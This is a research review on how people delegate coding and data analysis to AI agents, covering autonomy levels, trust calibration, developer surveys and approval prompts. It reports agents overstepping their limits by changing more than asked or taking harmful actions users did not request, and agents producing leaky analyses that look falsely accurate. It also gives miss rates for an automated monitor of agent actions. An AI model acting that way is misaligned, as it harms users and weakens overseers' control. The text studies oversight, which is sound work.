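# Calibrated Delegation of Data Analysis and Coding to AI Agents

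## Delegation, trust and reliability: the terms

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that carries out tasks of many steps by acting on a computer, for example by running commands, editing files or querying data. To delegate is to give an agent such a task and the freedom to make decisions and act on it. Programmers now delegate bug fixes and whole features, and analysts delegate questions to be answered from data. The person delegating has to decide how much the agent may do before someone looks at its work, and how much of the finished work someone will check. Delegation is calibrated when the agent's freedom and the amount of checking fit how often, and how badly, the agent fails at that kind of task.

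*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation as a sequence of decisions that transfer authority and responsibility along with the task and establish who is accountable for the outcome.

### A bug fix and an analysis

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to fix the monthly sales page, which leaves out all orders from the last day of the month. The developer can first check the agent's approach before any code changes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a "plan mode" for this. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent in this mode reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a proposal, but normally cannot edit the source code until the developer approves. The developer can rewrite the plan, send it back, or approve it and choose how closely to supervise the work that follows.

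Action approval is a person's decision to let an agent run a particular command, such as the existing tests, or use a particular resource, such as the orders table. In manual mode, Claude Code pauses for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. A looser mode lets the agent edit files in the project folder without approval, which suits developers who prefer to read the changes afterwards. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in the person's place. Anthropic made this the default for its individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The developer can also watch the output and interrupt the agent.

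The finished fix usually arrives as a pull request. GitHub, a site where teams keep shared code, describes this in *About pull requests* as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch (a separate line of work) into another. Merging a change makes it part of the shared code. Reviewers see the changed lines, called the diff, and the results of automated checks. A maintainer, who decides which changes enter the shared code, merges or rejects the proposal.

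GitHub adds two more checks when its own agent, Copilot, opens the pull request. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, automated workflows such as test runs wait for a person to click a button, because a workflow can have access to passwords and other secrets. If a project requires approvals, the developer whose review Copilot requests cannot provide one, so another reviewer must. Administrators can loosen these rules. *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that removes the click so that test results come back sooner. Six months later, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a setting, off by default, that lets administrators count an AI reviewer's approval toward a project's required number.

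After the merge, the fix goes into production (the shop's live site), where the developer can compare the page with a hand count of orders. A person might therefore look at the repair, which may be one line long, at seven points: the plan, the individual actions, the running output, the start of the workflows, the diff, the second approval and the live page.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) treats code review and action approval as separate forms of assurance, because the effects of an action may never appear in the code. For example, a command can delete data and a file read can expose a secret, and neither will show up in the diff.

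The data analysis example here is the running example from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), in which a user wants to know how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The agent drafts a plan, searches the literature, narrows the request to a few research questions, downloads datasets, writes code to analyse them and writes a report on the results. The user may check the plan, the references, the research questions, the choice of data, the code and the draft. Whether or not they do, they have to step in if a site requires a login.

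Data analysis has no equivalent of the merge in coding. The user accepts the analysis by using it, say by copying a figure into a briefing, and no step requires a second person to look at it first. The choices that most affect the answer, such as which dataset to use or which years to compare, are also made partway through the work, so a reader of the polished report can easily miss them.

### Five levels of autonomy

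Autonomy is how much an agent may do before a person must approve or check its work. Feng and colleagues define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They describe five levels, each named after the user's role at that level. They run the same request through all five with the same model and tools, so that only the user's role changes.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | Where the user can check the analysis |
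|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request; the user plans and directs | At every step: the user picks the sources and data and takes or leaves each suggestion |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and works in parallel with the user | The user edits the plan, may keep the data analysis, and can take over any step |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | The user comments on plan, references and findings, and can pause the agent but not take over |
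| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it hits an obstacle or a consequential action | The user supplies a login or key and confirms the report's format; the plan is only for information |
| 5 | Observer | Does everything | The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch |

People can therefore choose how much autonomy to give an agent for each task. A strong agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, and a weaker one can run alone on simple, well-defined jobs. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to act, which depends on the agent's tools. An agent that runs unsupervised but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. Claude Code has separate settings for the two. Permission modes determine whether the agent asks before an action, while a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, limits what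 the action can reach. A person who is uneasy about an agent can therefore restrict what it can access and still let it work unsupervised.

The three authors think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, since simple errors can compound over many steps when nobody intervenes. They allow for exceptions when the environment is sealed and cannot affect the outside world, or when the material is so complex that the user's interventions would make the result worse.

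Scales of this kind are old. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts the five levels and traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment from a distance. The terms are still not standard, however. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes a scale on which the AI is a "consultant" at level 2 and a "collaborator" at level 3. Feng and colleagues use the same two words in the opposite order, and they apply them to the human. A product description that promises a "level 3 collaborator" therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the term describes the AI or the human.

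The levels are also awkward for describing what people do. When Wu and colleagues piloted a survey of developers, participants found the five roles difficult and slow to interpret, and the researchers replaced them with a five-point scale running from close supervision to independent work. One reason may be that a single working session can cross several levels, as when a developer edits a plan, approves a few commands and then leaves the agent to work unattended. Another is that the levels describe how an agent is designed, which can differ from how it is used. Based on public releases in June 2025, Feng and colleagues placed GitHub's Copilot agent at level 3 and Devin, Cognition's coding agent, at level 4, but a developer who merges either agent's work without reading it is in practice an observer.

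### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief about how well an agent will perform, and reliance is what the person does with its work: uses it unchecked, checks it or rejects it. This distinction comes from research on older kinds of automation. In *Trust in Automation*, a review of that research, Lee and See (2004) class trust as an attitude based on beliefs, and reliance as a behaviour. Trust guides reliance but doesn't determine it. Operators sometimes trust a system but leave it off because they lack the time to engage it or because the effort would outweigh the benefit. Similarly, a developer who thinks highly of an agent may correct a typo by hand because explaining it would take longer, and a developer with serious doubts may merge a change unread because the release is due in an hour. A survey about trust and a log of approvals therefore measure different things, and neither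 can replace the other.

In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley named the two ways reliance on automation goes wrong, misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor automation poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, often caused by frequent false alarms. Lee and See give examples of each. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

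Over-delegation, the counterpart of misuse, is giving an agent more freedom than its performance on that kind of task warrants. Under-delegation, the counterpart of disuse, is giving it less than its performance warrants. Parasuraman and Riley also use the term abuse for cases in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how the people around it will then perform. This applies to agents because many of the check points in the bug fix are settings that a vendor or an administrator picks, so a developer may be working at a level of autonomy that she didn't choose.

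Lee and See call the aim appropriate reliance, and they argue that it depends in part on how well trust matches what the system can do. They describe that match in several ways. Calibration is the overall correspondence between trust and capability. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Functional specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions or to the system as a whole. Trust can have one of these properties without the others.

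### Fixes and migrations

Suppose an agent succeeds on 90 of 100 small fixes and on 40 of 100 database migrations, which change a database's structure and carry the existing records over to the new layout. Its user expects a 65% chance of success on every task. She correctly expects 130 successes over the 200 tasks, but only because two errors cancel. She expects 65 successes on each type of task, which is 25 too few for the fixes and 25 too many for the migrations.

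In Lee and See's terms, her trust is well calibrated overall but has no resolution, because she trusts the agent equally on two kinds of task where its capability differs greatly. Her trust also has no functional specificity. She trusts the agent too little on fixes and too much on migrations, so she is liable to disuse it for fixes and misuse it for migrations.

The mistake causes her to miss more of the agent's failures. Suppose she has time for 100 careful reviews and, for simplicity, that a careful review finds whatever is wrong. The agent has failed on 70 of the 200 tasks. If she has no reason to prefer one kind of task and picks at random, she will catch about 35 of the failures and miss about 35. If she uses the same 100 reviews to check every migration and no fixes, she will catch 60 and miss 10.

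Even the 65% holds only for an equal mix of fixes and migrations. In a month with 180 fixes and 20 migrations, the same agent would be expected to succeed on 170 of the 200 tasks, or 85%, with no change in its success rate on either kind of task.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make a related criticism of the average scores developers usually use to compare agents. Two agents can have the same score even though one fails on particular tasks that a user could foresee and the other fails at random. They borrow a broader idea of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A reliable agent gives similar results when it repeats a task (consistency) and still performs well when someone rewords the instruction or a tool times out (robustness). Its stated confidence is a good guide to whether it will succeed (predictability),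 and its failures do limited damage, which is all they mean by "safety".

They distinguish two properties under predictability, calibration and discrimination, as the example does. Calibration means that stated probabilities match results, so tasks given an 80% chance of success succeed about 80% of the time. Discrimination means that the successes got higher scores than the failures. The user's flat 65% forecast is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because it gives every task the same score.

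### Calibrated probabilities and calibrated delegation

Suppose the user now learns from experience to expect a 90% success rate on fixes and 40% on migrations. Her estimates are as good as the record allows, but she also needs to consider the consequences of failure when deciding how much freedom to give the agent. One of the fixes might be in the code that charges customers' cards, where there is a one-in-ten chance of a failure that could bill people twice. One of the migrations might run on a throwaway copy of the database, where recovering from a failure takes only a few minutes and a fresh copy. She would be sensible to read every line of the fix and let the migration run, the reverse of what she might do based on success rates alone.

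The effort needed to check an agent's work also matters. If a script can compare every record before and after a migration in a minute, an agent that fails more often than not may still be worth using, because the script reveals its failures immediately. But confirming that an agent chose the right comparison group for an analysis could take nearly as long as doing the analysis.

Tomašev and colleagues include criticality, reversibility and verifiability among the features of a task that should shape how people delegate it. Criticality is how severe the consequences of failure are, reversibility is how far someone can undo the effects, and verifiability is how hard and expensive it is to validate the outcome. Deleting a database or sending an email outside the company calls for tighter limits on the agent's authority than drafting that email. If a machine can check the result, as with a mathematical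 proof, people can delegate the task to an agent they have no particular reason to trust. Roughly, a check is worth making when the loss it is likely to prevent outweighs the time and money it takes.

What people need to know about an agent also depends on how they will use its work. V, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, consider a single patch that repairs a failing test. If a developer reads the patch before accepting it, the concern is whether it is correct and fits the surrounding code, and the developer will notice if it does not. If the agent commits the same patch without review, the main concern is how severe a failure would be, since nobody will spot a subtly wrong patch until it breaks in production. Consistency also matters more, because the same agent will make the next such decision unsupervised. A record of 90 good fixes in 100,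 all read before merging, is a sound reason to keep delegating fixes but a much weaker reason to stop reading them, because review kept the other ten out.

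## How people decide what to hand to an agent

Anyone with a coding agent must decide whether to use it for a task and, if so, how much freedom to give it. In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers about both decisions. All of them already used coding agents, half of them daily, so the sample leaves out people who tried agents and gave up.

### Reasons for keeping a task

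The surveyed developers' most common reason for working without an agent was that doing the task themselves would be faster or easier (59%). About half (51%) wanted to understand the problem deeply or practise a skill, and 38% kept a task when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the work itself. One complained of "spending more time explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions".

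These reasons mostly concern the developer's own time and learning. Ease of checking and the harm mistakes could do came up more when Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy. Developers asked for more reliable work in 66% of the 175 answers the researchers coded. They asked for agents that show what they are doing and why in 35%, for limits such as permissions and security safeguards in 34%, and for ways to contain or undo mistakes in 19%. One developer would happily give an agent a lot of freedom if it could not easily cause a "large, silent failure". An agent could meet that condition even if it failed just as often, as long as its failures were small or easy to notice.

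Delegating can save more effort on tasks that are harder to check. In the same survey, 64% used agents to offload tedious or repetitive work and 54% to explore unfamiliar codebases or technologies. A developer can easily check repetitive work because she knows what it should look like. An agent may save her more effort in an unfamiliar codebase, but she is less able to tell whether its work is right.

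In 2025, experienced developers seem to have been cautious about what they handed to agents. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reports observations of 13 developers and a survey of 99, all with at least three years of professional experience. These developers found agents suitable for straightforward, repetitive tasks and did not use them for core business logic or complex work. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so developers probably delegate more now.

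### How much autonomy developers accept

In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 Microsoft developers where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. From the written answers, the researchers inferred the highest level of autonomy each developer would tolerate on each task mentioned, for a total of 1,535 ratings. Three AI models assigned the ratings by majority vote, and two researchers who recoded a sample agreed closely with the models.

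The scale has five levels but differs from the one by Feng and colleagues. At level 1 AI takes no part, and at level 2 it only makes suggestions. At level 3 it produces work that takes effect only once the developer approves it. At level 4 it goes ahead unless the developer vetoes the result, and at level 5 it works with minimal human involvement.

The median answer was level 3. About 74% of answers were at level 3 or below, 10% at level 4 and 16% at level 5. Most of these developers would let AI write the code but would require their approval before it took effect.

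Participants' willingness to accept more autonomy varied with the kind of work. Compared with ordinary development such as coding and bug fixing, the odds of accepting more autonomy were 1.67 times as high for testing, code review and security work, 0.42 times as high for design and planning, and 0.33 times as high for a mixed category of mentoring, learning, documentation and communication. Participants saw planning mistakes as hard to reverse, and one warned that misalignment at that stage "can derail entire projects". Checking is already part of testing, and Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that this makes letting AI act seem less risky.

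Some of the influences had little to do with the agent. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less likely to let AI produce the work rather than just make suggestions. Accountability had no clear effect on the next step, where approval becomes an optional veto. Developers who identified strongly with a task were less willing to give up their approval, and those who found the task demanding were more willing. "There is simply too much work to do," wrote one who accepted level 5. A heavy workload doesn't make an agent more reliable, so it could plausibly lead to over-delegation.

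Experience with AI tools and tolerance for risk also went with accepting more autonomy. Years of software engineering did not.

Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they actually give agents, using their five-point scale, where 5 means the agent works independently. Developers most often gave a 4 or 5 for testing (53%) and documentation (51%), and least often for planning (34%) and security and compliance (39%). Planning was also near the bottom in the Microsoft survey. Security is harder to compare because the Microsoft survey groups it with testing, but developers in that survey who would hand over security scans still wanted to make the final assessment themselves before a merge.

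The Microsoft answers are probably also about a year older. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) describes a July 2025 survey that went to 8,000 Microsoft developers and produced 860 usable responses. Choudhuri and colleagues' figures also come to 860 before their last exclusion, so both papers probably used the same survey. In that exclusion, they dropped 412 people, almost half the respondents, because their written answers had too little content. This may have left a group with stronger opinions than usual.

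### Differences between developers

Each developer in the survey by Wu and colleagues could rate 11 activities, which let the researchers separate two sources of variation. Their model treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + developer's tendency + activity's tendency + remainder

The developer's tendency reflects that some people give agents more freedom for all activities, and the activity's tendency reflects that people on average give more freedom for, say, testing than for planning. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variance in ratings (a measure of how widely they spread), and differences between activities for 2.1%. Neither accounted for the remaining 70.3%.

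In this model, these percentages are also correlations. Two ratings by the same developer for different activities correlate at about 0.28, and two ratings of the same activity by different developers correlate at about 0.02. Knowing that a task is testing therefore barely helps predict how much freedom a particular developer will allow. Even for testing, 12% of developers closely supervised the agent, and even for planning, 13% let it work independently.

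Developers may still take the task into account in ways the model does not attribute to it. Suppose one developer lets agents run freely on tests but supervises documentation closely, and a colleague does the opposite. Both distinguish between tasks, but their differences cancel out in the activity averages, so the model puts them in the remainder, along with noise in the answers. The survey also could not detect whether developers adjust for stakes within an activity, because a single rating for "testing" has to cover both a throwaway script and the tests for a payment system.

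Developers disagree widely about which activities agents should have more freedom in. Some of this disagreement may be justified, since they work on different codebases with different agents. But people also disagree when the software, tasks and agent are the same.

In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) gave 73 students the same 16 small tasks in a web application for managing users and posts. Fifty of them had an AI assistant that could carry out the operations on request. Half of these students could choose freely between the assistant and the ordinary menus, and the researchers told the other half to rely on the assistant as much as possible. Differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in how many messages they sent the assistant, and some students hardly used it even when told to.

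The risk of the operation had no significant effect on how many messages students sent. They averaged 0.39 messages per task both when deleting records and when reading them, although a deletion is much harder to undo. This is weak evidence that people disregard risk, because message counts don't show how carefully students used the assistant, and a mistaken deletion in an application built for an experiment has no consequences for the student. The assistant also did not save time. Average task times ranged from 47 to 52 seconds across the groups, and the differences were not significant.

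The Microsoft data show a similar pattern. In Choudhuri and colleagues' statistical model, the kind of work, developers' feelings about each task, and their experience and attitudes together explained only 7% of the variation in how much autonomy developers accepted. Adding a separate baseline for each developer raised this to 49%.

One person's level of delegation might carry across tasks for several reasons. Wu and colleagues point to the tools' permission settings, which often cover an entire session or project regardless of the task. Dizon and colleagues suggest a general disposition to trust machines, though they did not measure it. People might also form one opinion of an AI system and apply it to every task.

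Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied delegation with 240 people. Participants checked grammar, planned travel and answered questions about images with a simulated AI system. The researchers had fixed the AI's accuracy separately for each task. On each trial, participants either accepted the AI's answer or acted independently. Their choices depended mainly on how accurate they believed the AI was, and less on how confident they were in themselves.

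Those beliefs carried over from task to task. Each extra 10 points in a person's estimate of the AI's accuracy at the end of one task went with an extra 3 to 4 points at the start of the next. People also learned slowly within each task, at about half the rate prescribed by Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

Suppose a user believes that an AI is right 80% of the time, as firmly as if she had already seen it get 8 out of 10 answers right. She then sees it get only 4 of the next 10 right. Under Bayes' rule, she should in effect pool the two sets, giving 12 right out of 20, and lower her estimate to 60%. If she adjusts by only half as much as she should, her estimate falls to 70%. Similarly, a developer who moves from small fixes to database migrations could start with too much confidence and then lose it too slowly.

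The participants in that experiment had to either accept the AI's answer or work alone. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) reports 392 trials in which people could also use the AI and verify its work. They chose to verify in 59% of trials, to reject the AI's help in 29% and to delegate fully in 12%. Even when they rated their trust as high, they kept control in 79% of trials. However, these were statements of intent, and people may verify less often than they say they will.

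### When developers step in

Delegation continues after the agent starts work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. Developers had stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way (65%), because its approach was wrong or overcomplicated (54%), or because it had changed more than they asked (51%). Fewer had stepped in because the agent was about to modify files it should not touch (35%) or run a risky or destructive command (34%).

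When developers were asked where agents should stop and check in, 65% named changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% named ambiguous instructions. Developers tended to want check-ins for problems they had already had. Among those who had intervened because an agent used too much time or money, 63% wanted it to check in when it used more than expected, compared with 20% of the others. Among those who had corrected a misunderstood task, 66% wanted a pause when instructions were ambiguous, compared with 40% of the others.

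Wu and colleagues found no such link for risky commands. If developers mostly learn where to put checks from failures they have seen, they will be slow to guard against rare, very damaging ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) supplements these self-reports with usage records. In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without manual approval, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also increased, from about 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops.

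Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Newcomers approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That interpretation matches what the 57% in the survey said about themselves.

Other explanations are possible, some of which Anthropic raises. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The default setting at the time required manual approval, so auto-approval rose partly because people changed the setting as they got to know the product. Now that auto mode is the default on many plans, new users may start with far fewer manual approvals.

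The comparison is also partly between casual users and enthusiasts. The auto-approval figures, which Anthropic published in February 2026, cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who dislike or distrust an agent would rarely get that far.

The records also don't show how closely experienced users supervise the 91% of turns they don't interrupt. The user may have watched such a turn and been satisfied, or may not have been watching at all.

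The reasons for interrupting an agent look much the same in the session data and the survey. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by complaints that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Preventing a dangerous action was not among the five common reasons listed. An AI model inferred these reasons from the sessions, whereas the survey relied on developers' memories, so their agreement is some evidence that the reasons are accurate.

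The agent also affects how much autonomy it exercises, because it can stop and ask. Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops), and less often to clarify a vague request (13%) or get approval before acting (11%). It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

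People may be less involved in an agent's work when the task is harder. Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models. It found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. One likely reason for the difference is that approving every step becomes tedious when there are hundreds.

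### Planning, execution and expertise

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looks at who makes the decisions in Claude Code sessions. It covers about 400,000 interactive sessions by about 235,000 people from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each transcript, labelled each as planning (what to do and what counts as done) or execution (how to do it), and attributed it to the user or the agent.

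On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. For the shop's sales page, the developer would typically decide that the last day's orders must appear and choose how to tell whether the fix works, while the agent would choose which file to edit and what code to write.

The split between planning and execution works less well in data analysis. The choice to drop or keep incomplete records, for example, can change the answer, even though it may look like a detail of execution. An analyst who keeps the planning and delegates the rest could hand over more of the substantive decisions than a programmer who does the same.

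Anthropic also used a classifier to rate each user's apparent expertise in the task, from novice to expert. The ratings were based on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked the agent to verify, and whether the user tended to correct the agent or the agent tended to correct the user. An accountant who has never written Python can count as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must enforce. In typical sessions, a novice's message led to about 5 agent actions and an expert's to about 12.

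To measure success, Anthropic used two definitions:

- In a *judged success*, a classifier reads the whole transcript and concludes that the person achieved what they set out to do.
- A *verified success* also needs at least one hard signal in the transcript. The classifier looks for passing tests, for commits (saved code changes) or pull requests that match the work, and for explicit confirmation from the user.

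Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Novices had at least partial success in 77% of sessions, compared with 91% to 92% for the other users. These figures adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value, its subject, the month and whether the user had a software-related job. When sessions ran into trouble, novices abandoned 19% of them without achieving anything, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

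Occupation mattered less than expertise. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs.

Part of the link between expertise and success may come from how Anthropic measured them, since both ratings come from the same transcript. A user who asks for tests looks more expert and is also more likely to end the session with a passing test. That cannot explain the whole link, because success also rises with expertise on the looser measure, which doesn't require hard evidence such as a passing test. But a session in which the agent repeatedly corrects the user may look both inexpert and unsuccessful, and that problem affects both measures of success.

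The classifiers also cannot detect what happened afterwards, such as whether the code went into production, failed a week later or was never run again. The study leaves out automated use, in which a program rather than a person starts the agent. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity.

The success measures are probably even weaker for data analysis. Many analyses end without a commit or a test suite, so a sound analysis may not count as verified. If the classifier misses an error, it may also judge a plausible but wrong analysis a success. Writing and data analysis together grew from about 10% to 20% of sessions over the seven months.

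### How people delegate an analysis

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company carry out the same data analysis. Five were data scientists, and the rest were designers, product managers and software engineers. Each had 30 minutes with GitHub Copilot's agent to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company. The dataset did not record who had left, as the instructions stated, so participants had to construct a substitute.

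In the researchers' trials, the agent tended to define "likely to leave" using certain variables and then predict that label from the same variables. This circular method, a form of label leakage, made the model appear over 90% accurate even though it gave no information about who would leave.

Participants differed most in how they began. Nine pasted the instructions into the agent and asked for a plan or a solution. Five explored the data first and broke the task into parts, and four of those five were experts, based on their self-rated data-science skills.

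Some novices delegated analysis because they lacked the knowledge to do it themselves and saw no alternative. One designer said, "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to." As a result, the people with the most analysis to check were the least able to check it. By contrast, many of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues saw wanting to learn as a reason to keep a task.

Some participants also considered the stakes and their familiarity with the data. Another designer would not have handed over the whole task at once if they had to present the result to leadership and answer for it. One data scientist normally reads only the agent's summaries but starts more manually with an unfamiliar dataset. Another stayed hands-off throughout and said, "I don't verify thousands of lines of code." He gave the work to three subagents (helper agents that the main agent directs) and ran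 out of time before reviewing the result.

Before the session, participants in this study also rated how involved they usually are when working with agents, and the researchers later rated their actual involvement on the same five-point scale. Of the 12 novices, 7 were less involved than they had said and none was more involved, with an average gap of about one point. Experts' self-ratings were close to the researchers' ratings on average, though some rated themselves too high and others too low. The first rating referred to their usual work and the second to an unfamiliar task, which may explain some of the gap. Still, these results are a reason to be careful with surveys that ask people how closely they supervise agents.

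Participants who were more involved in the analysis understood it better but finished less of it. Those who understood their analysis well completed 30% of the required notebook on average, compared with 76% for those who understood it poorly. The short session probably made this trade-off worse, since the original assignment, a take-home test for job applicants, allowed several days.

Finishing was a poor indicator of quality. Of the 15 notebooks that contained a working model, 11 had label leakage, and none of the 11 people responsible, four of whom were experts, noticed it. The AI model that Ma and colleagues used for preliminary grading also missed the leakage in some notebooks, and most of the human graders' corrections to its scores concerned this error. A classifier that judges success from a transcript could also miss the leakage and count such a session as a success.

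## What human review and approval catch

Code review and action approval check different things. A reviewer reads a finished change at her own pace and can return to it later. Someone approving an action has to predict what a command will do, often in the middle of other work. Code review can miss a harmful action because the action may leave no trace in the diff. Careful approval of every command still wouldn't tell a developer whether the resulting code is correct, such as whether the shop's sales page now counts the last day of the month.

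### Careful reviewers and quick approvals

Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review, from going online to running destructive commands. Overall, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a gap that chance could easily produce in a sample of 203.

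The developers paid some attention to risk. Only 21% often let an agent read passwords or other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for accessing the internet or other outside services. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. But developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to review approval requests less closely, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access.

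About three quarters of the developers knew of a security or privacy incident, or a worrying practice, involving agents. Surprisingly, 70% of these developers often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none.

This doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless. The survey recorded both answers at the same time, so it can't show which came first, and developers who approve things unread may run into more incidents. Heavy users may also hear of more incidents and face more prompts. Wu and colleagues tested this explanation by adjusting for how often and how long each developer had used agents, and the odds were still 2.8 times as high among the aware group. The adjustment is rough, though, since one daily user may see ten prompts a day and another two hundred. The survey also didn't measure workload or the kind of task, either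 of which could affect both answers. To find out whether awareness changes behaviour, researchers would have to tell a random half of a group about incidents and compare what both halves approve.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a 93% approval rate for prompts.

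A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention. If one command in 200 is harmful, a perfect reviewer will still approve 99.5% of them. Plans give people more to disagree with than commands do. A user may reject a plan because she prefers another approach or forgot to mention something, so the 39% shows that people engage with plans but doesn't measure how many bad plans they catch.

Better evidence suggests that many people approve permission prompts without reading them carefully. Of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 3 said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to make prompts go away. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched to a mode without prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026),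 a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, cautions against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since it may come from habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work.

Human review misses problems partly because approval prompts show too little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line, which gives people far less information than a diff or a plan. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents working on people's files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't tell the user enough to make an informed choice.

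### A planted dangerous command

To measure how often people catch harmful actions, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what looked like a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of these commands ran. The testers refused them 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, the automated check that can review actions in a person's place, blocked 89% of the same commands.

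Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the commands, only 6 more than the automated check stopped on its own. About one in ten would have got past both.

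The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit is the likely reason, but testers who click quickly also get through more prompts, so those who reached the fiftieth may have been less careful from the start.

The 13.6% probably understates how careful developers are when they have something to lose, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study, where no command could harm their own projects. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, although not on what, which tends to make people more careful. The study was realistic in one important way, since each tester saw a single dangerous command among many routine ones.

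The comparison with the automated check needs more caution. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result in the announcement that made the product the default. The planted commands were "clearly dangerous", the kind of action the check is meant to block. The headline figures also leave out false alarms, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

In the earlier article, Anthropic reported that the check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees. But it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Because that is only about nine misses, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic wrote then that the check was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and its August announcement still recommends that people review changes to such infrastructure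 themselves.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier.

Together, these results are good evidence that routine prompts stop few dangerous commands, but weaker evidence about how a developer would respond to a rare prompt about her own production database.

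### What the approver can see

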